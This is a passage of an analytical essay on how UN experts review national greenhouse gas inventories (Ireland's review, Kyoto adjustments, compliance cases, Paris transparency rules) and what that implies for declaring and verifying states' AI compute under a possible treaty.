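The guidelines do not fix the size of the team. An inventory covers energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste, so a team with one specialist for each sector and a generalist for matters such as uncertainty has six members. A centralized team reviewing four inventories needs more people.

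Seven experts reviewed Ireland's inventory in September 2023, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review of the inventory submission of Ireland* (2024). Two came from Brazil, two from Ukraine, and one each from Denmark, India and Japan. Two of the experts specialized in energy. The lead reviewers were the generalist, from Brazil, and the waste specialist, from Ukraine. They gave the team the required mix of a lead reviewer from an Annex I country (Ukraine) and one from a non-Annex I country (Brazil).

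Lead reviewers coordinate the questions to the state and make sure that the team follows the guidelines and gives priority to problems from earlier reviews. A secretariat official organises the work. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of staff doing this job at about 25.

A reviewer who works for a government might still be lenient with an ally or harsh with a rival. The guidelines limit this risk by making the whole team responsible for the report, so a biased reviewer would have to convince colleagues from several other countries to accept a finding.

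### What the team examines

A team can't check every number in a week, so under the guidelines it should concentrate on key categories, problems that earlier teams raised, and anything the state has recalculated. It should give most attention to issues that affect the level or trend of national emissions. If a state thinks an improvement would take too much work for the difference it would make, the state can give the team an estimate of both.

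Reviewers also look for missing categories and for contradictions between the tables and the written report. They check that the state has reported its actual emissions rather than figures adjusted for a mild winter or for trade in electricity.

A state could use recalculations to make its emissions cuts look larger, by raising its estimate for 1990 and leaving recent years alone. A desk team must therefore analyse any recalculation that changed a category by more than 2 percent, or the national total by more than 0.5 percent, in any year. In the earlier example, the move from a default to a national coal factor changed the estimate by 3 percent, so a desk team would have to examine the laboratory evidence for it. Centralized and in-country teams compare recalculated figures with earlier submissions whatever the size of the change.

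During a visit, the team also follows the documentation from data collection to the reported estimate. It looks at who supplies the data, who checks them and how the agency keeps its records. In Ireland, staff showed the reviewers the electronic files behind the whole inventory.

One of those files contained the calculation for refrigerant gases that leak from car air conditioning. Ireland's published report described the method but didn't give the values. The spreadsheet showed that the compilers had assumed 90 percent of new cars had air conditioning in every year since 2010. The team thought the true share was probably higher in recent years and recommended an update. A reviewer who had only the published report could not have questioned the 90 percent figure.

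### How reviewers found an Irish lead refinery

In its 2023 inventory, Ireland entered the code NO ("not occurring") for carbon dioxide from lead production. The review team found that the US Geological Survey, which collects statistics on minerals worldwide, listed about 17,000 tonnes a year of secondary (recycled) lead from Ireland, and noted that Ireland had a working lead refinery.

When the team raised this during the review, Irish officials replied that they had not known about the activity. They thought the emissions might already be in the inventory under energy. The team pointed out that the IPCC gives a default factor for secondary lead, 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal. This means that the refinery would emit roughly:

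17,000 tonnes of lead × 0.2 = 3,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

The published report lists the case as issue I.5, one of seven findings about missing categories or completeness. The team recommended that Ireland estimate the emissions and report them under lead production, or move them there if they were already in another category. Ireland's inventory agency responded in EPA's *Ireland's NIR 2024 Annex 5.1 Review recommendations* (2024), a table of the findings and what the agency has done about each. The agency said it would consider the lead recommendation in 2024 and provide an update in its 2025 submission.

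The refinery's emissions are trivial for Ireland, which emits about 60 million tonnes a year. Ireland could probably have left them out legitimately by entering NE ("not estimated") and showing that they were below the threshold for small sources, which would be about 30,000 tonnes. But the code it used meant that nobody in Ireland produced lead.

Ireland's compilers had overlooked the refinery, although it was not secret, and they were open about their mistake. The error was found because a foreign statistical agency had a record of the refinery. A government could overlook a data centre in the same way, and reviewers would need an independent record to notice the omission.

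The same team found other errors by comparing different sources:

- Ireland's energy statistics showed natural gas going to road transport, but the inventory reported none. The missing emissions came to about 6,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide over eight years, and Ireland has since added them.
- Almost all other states report refrigerant leaks from household fridges, but Ireland did not. The team doubted that no Irish household had ever bought a fridge containing these gases, and Ireland promised an update for 2025.
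- The implied factors for methane and nitrous oxide from gas flaring had fallen by a factor of one million since the previous submission. Ireland's own checks had missed the mistake because it changed that subcategory's total, in carbon dioxide equivalent, by only 0.1 percent. Ireland corrected it.

In each new report, the team must also track earlier recommendations, labelling each one "resolved", "addressing" or "not resolved" and explaining why. Some stay on the list for years. Reviewers of Ireland's 2015 inventory asked for a Tier 2 estimate of the carbon dioxide that escapes when farmers spread lime on acidic soil. By 2023 this recommendation was labelled "addressing", because Ireland had started a research project. The delay probably didn't make Ireland's emissions look lower than they were, since the reviewers considered the Tier 1 estimate conservative.

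### What a team can and cannot do

Reviewers get their information mainly by asking the state questions, which they may do at any stage. The state should make every reasonable effort to answer. Reviewers have no right to enter a building or take copies of a database. A state may label data confidential, but it should still find a way to let the team assess the data.

If a state does not answer and does not provide the data the team needs, the team must assume that the state broke the reporting rules, and the review report must clearly identify the case. Without this rule, a state with a weak estimate might do better to withhold its data than to provide it.

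The guidelines also cover states that respond to reviewers but don't fix the problem. If three successive reviews identify the same important issue and the state has not addressed it, the team includes a prominent paragraph in its report describing the issue and how many reviews have raised it. The report on Ireland has a separate section for such cases.

For states with only Convention duties, the team's powers end when its report is published. It cannot fine a state, and it cannot replace the state's number with its own, which Kyoto reviewers could do through adjustments.

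The team's remit is also narrow. It may identify an issue only where the state has failed to follow a binding requirement of the reporting rules or, for categories the state chose to include, the IPCC's general good practice. It can recommend that the state fix such an issue, but it can only encourage other improvements. It should not base a recommendation on outside data it can't show the state. It must also avoid political judgements, so it may say that a state has underestimated its methane emissions but not that those emissions are too high.

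The team and the state should make every effort to agree on the text of the final report. If they can't, the state may write its own explanation, which appears in a separate section. The state can't stop publication or delete the finding. This seems a sensible way to handle disagreement, since other governments can read both versions and decide which they believe.

### What changed with the first transparency reports

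When the first biennial transparency reports (BTRs) fell due at the end of 2024, the review rules in decision 18/CMA.1 replaced the 2014 guidelines for Annex I states that belong to the Paris Agreement. The new rules apply to these states even in years without a BTR. The legal basis for the change is in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019). The older arrangements still apply to Annex I states outside the Paris Agreement.

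Annex I states must still submit an inventory every year, but a team of experts now examines it only every second year, together with the BTR, in a technical expert review. The team also considers the state's progress towards its emissions target and, where relevant, the support the state has given to poorer countries. The team is not allowed to judge whether the target is ambitious enough. In the years between BTRs, the secretariat carries out a simplified review on its own.

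The table compares the 2014 guidelines with the rules that UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1 sets out.

| | 2014 guidelines | Paris rules |
|---|---|---|
| Review by an expert team | Every year | Every two years, with the BTR |
| Review in other years | None needed | Simplified review by the secretariat |
| In-country review | At least once every five years | For the first BTR, and for at least two BTRs in ten years |
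| First questions to the state | Two weeks before the review week | At least four weeks before |
| Final report | 20 weeks after the review week | About four months after the review week, and no more than 12 months after the process starts |
| State withholds data | Team presumes that it broke the rules | No such presumption |
| State ignores an issue in three reviews | Prominent paragraph in the report | No such rule |

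The rules on who may serve have changed little, except that experts can no longer skip the training course.

The last two rows of the table show real losses. The Paris rules require a state to cooperate with the team, but the review chapter does not say what happens if it doesn't. The three-review flag may be replaced in some form by the work of a separate committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement. The committee can look into "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in states' reports, but it has not yet settled the criteria for identifying them. Lead reviewers discussed at their May 2026 meeting how they could help, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

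Some reviews still miss their deadlines. A team visited Dublin from 28 April to 2 May 2025 to review Ireland's first biennial transparency report (BTR), but UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) is dated 2 June 2026, 13 months after the visit.

### How the simplified review works

The first full cycle of simplified reviews ran from April to August 2025 and covered 41 states. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) describes the method. The secretariat had no finished software for the job, so its staff built a tool in Excel that read the standard tables and ran seven checks:

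- It picked out recalculations that had changed any category above the small-source threshold by more than 2 percent.
- It searched for NE codes and for missing gases or sectors.
- It listed codes that had changed since the previous submission.
- It compared the reference and sectoral approaches for fuel, with a focus on gaps above 5 percent.
- It looked for sudden jumps by comparing each year-to-year change in a category with the category's whole history, and flagged any change more than three standard deviations from the average.
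- It compared implied emission factors with those of developed countries, and flagged any that were more than two standard deviations from the median.
- It noted new key categories.

Staff checked the output and sent each state a draft within six weeks. States had four weeks to comment, and the secretariat then had four weeks to publish the final version. Ireland submitted its 2025 inventory on 15 April and had its final report by 27 June, about ten weeks later. The full review of its 2023 inventory had taken nearly ten months from submission to publication.

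The tool produced 7,712 findings, or about 188 per state. Changes in codes accounted for 42 percent, jumps between years for 21 percent, and gaps between the two fuel calculations for 1.5 percent. Many findings probably have innocent explanations, and three states complained that they had to explain recalculations their written reports already covered. Most states that answered a survey found the process useful, particularly for spotting jumps and unusual emission factors. The secretariat keeps states' comments on individual findings for the next expert team.

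A simplified review would have missed the Irish lead refinery, because none of its seven checks uses outside statistics or flags a state that enters NO for the same source every year. A state that understated a source by the same proportion every year would also pass the test for sudden jumps. The tool can't assess the evidence behind a national emission factor, because it doesn't cover the written report. The lead reviewers have asked the secretariat to explore ways of assessing the written reports for the next cycle, in 2027, and to test whether AI tools could help.

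### Flexibility for developing countries

Developing countries are newer to this kind of scrutiny, and those that need an easier review may choose a centralized one instead of a visit. They also have three weeks rather than two to answer questions, and three months rather than one to comment on the draft report.

A state must explain the exceptions it uses for its data, but the lead reviewers agreed in May 2026 that it does not have to explain exceptions about how the review runs. It can take extra time without giving a reason, and the team notes the extra time in the introduction to its report.

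Least developed countries and small island states may also go through a centralized review as a group, in which one team reviews several reports. The first group of least developed countries did so in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2026.

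## What reviews correct, punish and miss

### How much review has corrected

People who run the reviews generally believe they work. Hanle and colleagues wrote that they had seen "material improvements" in states' reporting as a direct result of the process. They credited the recommendations and the education of the reviewers, who went home and improved their own countries' inventories. In 2010, experts told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that the process was rigorous, the reviewers well qualified and the feedback useful.

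These judgements are informed, but they come from people close to the process. Michael Gillenwater, one of Hanle's co-authors, had led development of the training programme for Kyoto reviewers, and graduates of the institute he co-founded made up over 30 percent of the UNFCCC's roster of experts. We also can't learn from their testimony by how many tonnes the reviews changed reported emissions.

Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, compared the work that goes into reviews with the resulting changes in reported emissions. Review teams and the secretariat spent about 4,000 working days a year on industrialised states' inventories, an average of about 90 for each of the 44 inventories of 2013.

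The benefit of this effort is hard to measure, because a figure may change for several reasons. A state might recalculate its cattle emissions because a reviewer complained, because a new farm survey came out, or because it had already planned to. Some of the benefit also goes unrecorded, since compilers who expect questions from foreign experts will probably document their work better and may catch mistakes before a reviewer sees them.

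Emissions from the lead refinery that reviewers found in Ireland would add almost nothing to the national total. Earlier reviews may have already removed Ireland's large errors, or reviewers may only be good at finding small ones.

A proper test of review's effect would compare similar states with and without it. Industrialised states all came under review at about the same time, so developing countries have to serve as a crude comparison group. An assessment of 369 inventories, presented in White (2024), *National GHG inventory capacity in developing countries*, found that roughly half of 133 developing countries had improved their inventory capacity and quality since 1997. As late as 2010, according to GAO, nobody reviewed these countries' inventories. Inventories can evidently improve without review, so review can't explain all of the improvement in industrialised states' inventories.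 But about half of the developing countries did not improve.

Reviewers can also be inconsistent. Hanle and colleagues noted that three years after the Parties introduced the threshold for small sources, reviewers were still struggling to apply it to every state in the same way.

### How Kyoto reviewers replaced a state's figure

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised state an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012 and let it sell whatever it did not use. A government that understated its emissions could therefore have sold allowances it needed to cover its real emissions, so recommendations alone were not enough.

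A state could gain even more by overstating its emissions in the base year, usually 1990. If it had promised an 8 percent cut, it received an allowance of 92 percent of its base-year emissions for each of five years, so every extra tonne it reported for the base year added 0.92 × 5 = 4.6 tonnes to its allowance.

In decision 20/CMP.1 of 2005, the Parties told reviewers how to calculate an adjustment. Suppose the country in the coal example reports 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from its cattle, using a national emission factor that it can't document. The review team lists this as a potential problem, and the country has six weeks to produce the evidence or a new estimate. If it does neither, the team makes its own estimate, usually with a simple IPCC method. Say the team multiplies the herd size by the default factor and gets 22 million tonnes.

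That figure might still be too low for this country's cattle, and the country would then gain by withholding its evidence. The team therefore multiplies its estimate by a conservativeness factor, which is larger when the estimate is more uncertain.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for a year in the commitment period | Factor for the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10–30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
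| 30–50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50–100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors for the commitment period match the 75th percentile of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve suited to quantities that can't be negative, so the true figure has about a one-in-four chance of being higher than the adjusted one. The base-year factors match the 25th percentile because the risk in the base year is an overestimate.

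With an uncertainty of 25 percent, the adjusted figure for cattle is:

22 million tonnes × 1.06 = 23.3 million tonnes

The country's total rises by 3 percent, from 111.8 to 115.1 million tonnes, and the country needs allowances for the extra 3.3 million. If it had instead claimed 25 million tonnes for its cattle in the base year, with the same lack of evidence, the team would have cut the claim to 22 × 0.94 = 20.7 million.

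A state could reject an adjustment, which sent the dispute to the Protocol's Compliance Committee, or later replace the adjusted figure with a properly documented estimate. States usually preferred to send a revised estimate within the six weeks, so the threat of adjustment probably led to more corrections than adjustment itself.

Large or repeated adjustments put a state's right to trade allowances at risk. The limits were:

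- more than 7 percent of the national total in any one year
- annual percentages that added up to more than 20 over the whole period
- adjustments in three years to the same key category, if it made up at least 2 percent of emissions.

At 3 percent a year, the example country would stay within the first two limits for all five years. But cattle produce far more than 2 percent of its emissions, so it would breach the last limit with its third adjustment.

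I think this approach is useful because it penalizes states for failing to report. A treaty body for compute could copy the arithmetic quite easily, provided its members agreed on the factors in advance.

### Greece and the Compliance Committee

When a Kyoto review team could not resolve a problem with a binding requirement, it recorded the problem in its report as a "question of implementation". The case then went to the Compliance Committee, whose enforcement branch had ten members serving in a personal capacity. If they could not reach consensus, a decision required a three-quarters majority that included majorities of both the members from industrialised states and the other members.

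The branch could declare a state in breach, demand a plan to fix the problem, and suspend the state's right to trade. If a state exceeded its allowance, the branch could also deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

Greece was the first state to lose its trading rights. Reviewers visited Athens in April 2007, when the government was moving the inventory from the National Observatory of Athens to the National Technical University. The team doubted that the new arrangements provided enough competent staff to produce inventories on time. Greece replied that it had since put a working system in place. The enforcement branch held a hearing in March 2008, and on 17 April it found Greece in breach and suspended its eligibility to trade.

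Greece had three months to submit a plan. It did so, and another review team examined the new system. The branch restored Greece's rights on 13 November 2008, ending a suspension of about seven months.

The branch punished Greece because Greek institutions might be unable to produce reliable emissions totals in future, not because a reported total was false. This approach, though it may look harsh, let the branch act before an error had entered the accounts and without having to prove that anybody had cheated.

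The branch took up seven more cases by the end of 2012. Five ended in suspensions:

| State | Found in breach | Main problem | Rights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | November 2009 | It had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base year | February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | Weak national inventory system | February 2011 |
| Romania | August 2011 | Weak national inventory system | July 2012 |
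| Ukraine | October 2011 | Weak national inventory system | March 2012 |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | Weak national inventory system | October 2012 |

Croatia's case was the only one of these about the size of an allowance. In 1990 Croatia had drawn some of its electricity from power stations in other parts of Yugoslavia, and it wanted those emissions counted toward its allowance. A decision under the Convention had allowed this, but the branch ruled that the decision did not apply to the Protocol. Croatia appealed, then dropped the appeal and accepted the lower allowance.

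Of the two remaining states, Canada was late setting up its registry of allowances but fixed the problem before the branch ruled. The branch found Slovakia in breach in 2012 and closed the case the following year.

Suspension gave governments a reason to fix problems quickly. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had large surpluses of emission allowances because much of their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, and they could not sell them while suspended. Most states recovered the right to trade within a year by hiring staff, clarifying who was responsible and passing another review.

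This record shows that the committee could discipline small and medium-sized economies that wanted to stay in the market, but it is weaker evidence of what the committee could do with a large state that expects a ruling against it. Canada's emissions were far above its allowance when it gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the Protocol. Its government estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounts were due, so the committee could never apply the 1.3 penalty to Canada.

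The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of these powers. C2ES's *Capitalizing On Transparency to Accelerate Climate Action* describes the agreement's reporting and review as "non-intrusive and non-punitive" by design.

### Reviewed figures in European Union law

The European Union kept the stricter approach for its own members. Its Effort Sharing Regulation sets an annual limit on each member state's emissions from sources outside the main EU carbon market, such as road transport, buildings, farming and waste. Experts working for the European Commission review the inventories used to check whether states have kept to those limits.

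If the experts find that a state has left out a source or misapplied the IPCC's methods, the state can send a revised estimate. If it doesn't, or if the new estimate is also faulty, the experts calculate a technical correction. The Commission then adopts the reviewed totals in a legal act, and those totals determine whether the state has complied. A state that exceeds its limit by 1 million tonnes has 1.08 million tonnes added to its emissions for the following year.

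The Commission is due to make its first compliance check under the current regulation in 2027, covering 2021 to 2025. A member state therefore has a strong reason to settle a doubtful figure during the review, while it can still supply its own number.

The EU can do this because its members have accepted a common executive and a court that can enforce EU law. States that signed a treaty on AI compute would have accepted neither, at least at first. Kyoto is therefore the more relevant precedent, although its penalties depended on states wanting to trade emissions. A compute treaty would have to offer a comparable benefit that it could withdraw, perhaps access to imported chips.

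### Figures that pass review and are still wrong

A state can pass review with a wrong figure, because the agreed methods may misestimate emissions from its oil wells or refrigerators. Reviewers can also do little about gaps in states' reporting of military fuel.

Scientists can check a greenhouse gas inventory without relying on its methods, because emissions end up in the air, where they can be measured. In a method called inversion, scientists start with a map of assumed emissions, often based on inventories. A weather model calculates the concentrations those emissions should produce at measuring stations or along a satellite's path. The scientists then adjust the map until the calculated concentrations match the measured ones as closely as the uncertainties allow.

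In *Re-evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a emissions inventory based on atmospheric observations* (2016), Say and colleagues used atmospheric measurements to estimate the UK's emissions of a refrigerant used in car air conditioning. By 2010, the UK's official figure was almost twice their estimate, a difference equivalent to 3.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. They traced much of the gap to doubtful assumptions about car air conditioning, especially how often garages refill it. The UK had been overstating its emissions, which a government has no obvious reason to do on purpose.

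The best-known gap is in the other direction, with the inventory apparently too low. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 percent more than in the inventory of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Alvarez and colleagues combined ground measurements at oil and gas sites and checked the results against aircraft surveys of areas that produced about 30 percent of US gas. They attributed the gap to inventory methods that miss leaks that occur when equipment malfunctions.

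*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) reports a larger gap. In the six producing regions surveyed, emissions averaged about 3 percent of the gas produced, roughly three times the rate implied by the national inventory. These regions don't represent the whole country, so actual national emissions are not necessarily three times the inventory total.

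In the US inventory, the EPA consistently exceeded the minimum requirements for detail and transparency, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group (EDF, 2026). Reviewers could follow its calculations from start to finish. But a well-documented calculation still gives too low a figure if its emission factor misses the worst leaks.

Atmospheric estimates also have problems, which are clearest in comparisons across countries. *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng et al., 2025) compared national inventories with 22 global inversions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. The inversions suggested that land in Russia and Canada had recently absorbed more carbon than the two governments reported, although the models differed considerably. Agreement between the inversions and the inventories varied for methane from developing countries.

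A reviewer therefore can't tell from a mismatch which estimate is right. Inversions have to separate human emissions from those of wetlands and forests, and measuring stations are sparse in much of the world. Inversions also tend to give totals for a gas and a region, whereas a review team must name the category and the rule that the state has broken. So the check works best when the state's own compilers use it, as the UK's do, to decide which of their assumptions to investigate.

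Compute declarations would lack even this imperfect check, because no set of measuring stations could estimate how many chips a country holds. The nearest substitutes are records of chip production and trade, and signs of large data centres, such as their electricity use. If every party to a treaty used the same wrong conversion factor for a chip, all their declarations could pass review even though their totals were wrong.

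### Whether there were enough reviewers

Warnings about a shortage of reviewers date back to at least 2010, when GAO recommended that the US State Department work with other governments to secure an adequate supply. The Paris Agreement then made the problem much bigger by extending full review to almost every country.

Hanle and colleagues estimated what this would require. If all Parties submitted their first BTRs in 2024, the process would need about three times as many experts as it had used in 2017 and 2018. The secretariat would need about 98 review officers to organise the work, and it had about 25. They also expected many of the most experienced reviewers to retire or change jobs. They proposed paying reviewers, at a cost of about $4 million a year, and letting international organisations and individuals, as well as governments, nominate them.

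The feared rush did not come, partly because many states were late with their reports. The secretariat had received 110 reports by 30 September 2025, nine months after the deadline. Review teams had completed 40 reviews by then and were working on ten more, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025).

The number of trained experts grew quickly. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) puts the number certified for the new reviews at 1,700. Far fewer have been needed so far. The 29 reviews of early 2025 involved 225 experts, or nearly eight per review, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025). By the end of the year, teams had completed 50 reviews with just over 300 experts, EnviroNews Nigeria reported.

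This suggests that certification was not the bottleneck. Certified experts still need employers who will release them for several weeks, and the secretariat needs money to bring them together. Lead reviewers meeting in May 2026 praised the secretariat's progress "despite financial constraints", according to UNFCCC. The reviews planned for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depended on extra funding. The lead reviewers also stressed the need to bring in new experts and give them practical training, because passing the exams had not fully prepared people for a real review.

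The latest count, as of 17 November, is 140 first reports and 112 completed reviews. It comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The conference ended without adopting a cover decision after a dispute over fossil fuels, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). The dispute was not about the figures, so there is little reason to doubt them.

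Nearly two years after the deadline, more than 50 Parties had still not reported, although the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report. Review teams had reviewed 80 percent of the reports submitted, which is much better than the 2019 warning implied.

The second round of reports, due by 31 December 2026, will be harder to review. In mid-November, 28 first-round reports still had no completed review. Teams completed about 62 reviews in the first ten and a half months of 2026. At that pace they could complete roughly 140 in two years, just enough for a second round of the same size but not for the backlog or reports from new states.

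Publication has also lagged behind the reviews. Teams had completed 40 reviews by September 2025, but the secretariat had published only 11 of the reports. UNFCCC (2026), a technical paper on developing countries' needs, drew on 91 of their BTRs but found only 17 published review reports at the end of May 2026. Until a report is public, other governments can't learn much from the review.

Review teams could save effort by assuming the previous team did its job and concentrating on what has changed, as Pulles and Hanle (2023) propose in *A fit for purpose approach for reporting and review*. This seems sensible for a mature inventory, but it could leave old oversights, such as Ireland's lead refinery, permanently uncorrected.

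### Who pays attention to the results

The Paris Agreement doesn't punish states for bad reporting, so its main pressure is embarrassment, which requires an audience. After the expert review, each state publicly presents its climate policies at a UN meeting and answers questions from other governments. This stage is called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress.

*At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* (Cogswell, 2026) describes the questions as non-confrontational but probing. In June 2026, other governments asked countries including Canada, Japan, Mexico and the UK how they would meet their 2030 targets. Nearly 50 countries had taken part before COP31. According to the draft decision, 80 had done so by 17 November, so about 30 more probably took part during the conference.

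*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 assessment from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that governments and civil society have given the public stage far less attention than its designers envisioned.

I expect a compute treaty would have less trouble finding readers, at least among governments. A small error in Ireland's reported emissions makes no difference to Japan's security, but rival states would read each other's compute declarations closely. The problem would more likely be getting states to publish anything.

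### When the United States stopped reporting

All of these procedures begin with a document that the state submits. In April 2025, the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, did not submit one. CBS News reported that it was the first time in nearly 30 years that the EPA had not published the national inventory.

The EPA had finished the inventory. EDF obtained the records under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them online. Americans could then read the inventory, but no UN team could review it because the government had not submitted it.

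Every industrialised state required to submit an inventory in 2025 did so except the United States. The UNFCCC secretariat's annual report on the reviews recorded the missing inventory in a footnote. EDF has said that Russia also failed to submit, but the secretariat's table shows that Russia's inventory arrived on 19 April 2025.

The United States was meanwhile leaving both treaties. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, the date given in the United Nations' notification to the other Parties, *United States of America* (2025). A month later it gave notice that it would leave the Convention too. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, about seven weeks before the next inventory would be due. Until the withdrawal takes effect, the United States remains a Party to the Convention and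 has a legal duty to report.

The Convention has no compliance committee to respond to this. Reviewers have no power to compile an inventory for a state that refuses to send one. Even the Kyoto penalties would have done little, because a state that is leaving has no trading rights to protect.

Outsiders have partly filled the gap, so the rest of the world still has a fair idea of what the United States emits. The University of Maryland published its own US inventory on 15 April 2026, the day the official one used to appear (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). In October, NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in US climate pollution* (2026) described the United States as the only major economy where emissions had risen dramatically in 2025.

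That knowledge depends on fuel statistics, satellite measurements and other data that somebody must keep collecting. In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending most of the programme under which large US facilities report their emissions. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* reported in 2026 that the EPA had not yet finalised the change and that some US states were considering their own rules. If the programme ends, outside compilers will lose plant-level figures they can't easily replace.

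If a state stopped declaring its compute, outsiders would find it harder to estimate than the emissions of a state that stopped reporting them. Emissions can be estimated from energy statistics, which existed long before the climate treaties and which governments need for other reasons. Public statistics on AI chips are much sparser, and the companies that make and buy the chips hold most of the detail. A compute treaty would therefore need to secure access to those companies' records before any large state had a reason to leave.

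## Estimating a state's AI compute in tiers

States that wanted to declare their compute would first need a rulebook like the IPCC Guidelines. It would have to specify which chips count, how to rate their speed and whether to include chips not yet installed. It would also have to specify which state reports a chip that is located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by customers in a third.

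These choices can matter more than the accuracy of the count. Suppose a hypothetical country, State A, has 100,000 A100s, 150,000 H100s and 60,000 B200s, three generations of Nvidia's AI chips, in its data centres. If it counts every chip on its soil at 16-bit precision, it has about 318,000 H100e. Other defensible rules would give 278,000 or 454,000.

### Which chips to count, and at what speed

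AI models run on laptops and phones as well as in data centres, as the OECD noted in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). No government will count every phone, so the rules need a cutoff.

A list of powerful chip models would be simple but easy to evade. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These cards are weak enough to comply with US export controls, so a list of top accelerators might well omit them. A cutoff based on a cluster's total capacity, like the 16 H100e in the Scher draft, would cover them in any large data centre.

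The rulebook must also set the precision for rating chips. The Scher draft uses 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses 8-bit ones because AI companies now widely train and run models at that precision. The choice rarely matters because most chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so the ratio between two chips stays the same. For example, a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e either way.

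The B200's conversion factor changes at 4 bits because the B200 has a 4-bit floating-point mode and the H100 doesn't. The H100 would have to do the same job at its 8-bit speed. On NVIDIA's figures, the factor would double to about 4.5, and State A's total would rise to 454,000 H100e with no added chips.

Even with an agreed precision, compilers could easily misread the data sheets. Nvidia advertises many speeds "with sparsity", which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Its H100 data sheet therefore lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which a compiler has to halve to get the 989 used to define an H100e. (The sheet does list 989, but for a different number format.) The sheet also covers a slower H100 for standard PCIe server slots, which would count as only 0.76 H100e. If all of State A's H100s were that version, its total would be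 283,000.

Nvidia's documents contain errors too. Its carbon footprint summary for a board of eight B200 chips gives their combined 32-bit speed as 600 petaFLOPS, or 600,000 trillion operations per second. Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's servers, lists 75 trillion for one chip, so eight should reach 600 trillion, a thousandth of Nvidia's figure. A treaty body should probably publish its own table of conversion factors, as the IPCC does for emission factors, rather than leave each state to read the data sheets.

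Speed leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. NVIDIA (2023) rates the H200 at the same 16-bit speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, although it has 76 percent more memory and reads from it 43 percent faster. Both help when a chip runs a large model for customers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By that index, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit speed alone grew 2.6-fold. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, argues that a single operation on some newer chip designs does more work than one on a GPU, the type of chip Nvidia makes.

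The OECD's experts could not define one unit that covered every aspect of AI compute. The H100e is a convention, like the table that converts methane into carbon dioxide equivalent. States could declare memory in an extra column so that the treaty's members could later change the unit without recounting the chips.

### Chips in storage

AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. That is about 600,000 H100e, nearly twice State A's whole fleet.

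An emissions inventory doesn't count stockpiled coal until it is burned, but a compute declaration measures what a state could do, and a stored chip may be only weeks from use. If stored chips didn't count, a state near its ceiling could keep a reserve in a warehouse and install it after the reporting date. If they counted in full, totals would include hardware that has no building or power supply. The simplest answer is to declare installed and stored chips on separate lines and to specify which a ceiling applies to.

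Outsiders also need to know the difference between delivered and running chips. Epoch tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, so its figures could exceed a state's count of running chips even if both were correct.

The Hong Kong chips also show that location can be hard to define. Hong Kong is part of China, but it has its own customs border, and the central government had not approved large imports across it. A rulebook would have to name the territories each declaration covers, as climate treaties do.

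### Location, owner or customer

The OECD blueprint leaves governments to decide whether compute is "domestic" if a foreign company owns it or if it is located in another country. That decision affects a lot of hardware because most of the leading AI developers rent their chips. OpenAI, for example, used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

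The same gap appears in other parts of the industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but found only one on Swiss soil. Vietnam's companies held one position, while four were located in Vietnam.

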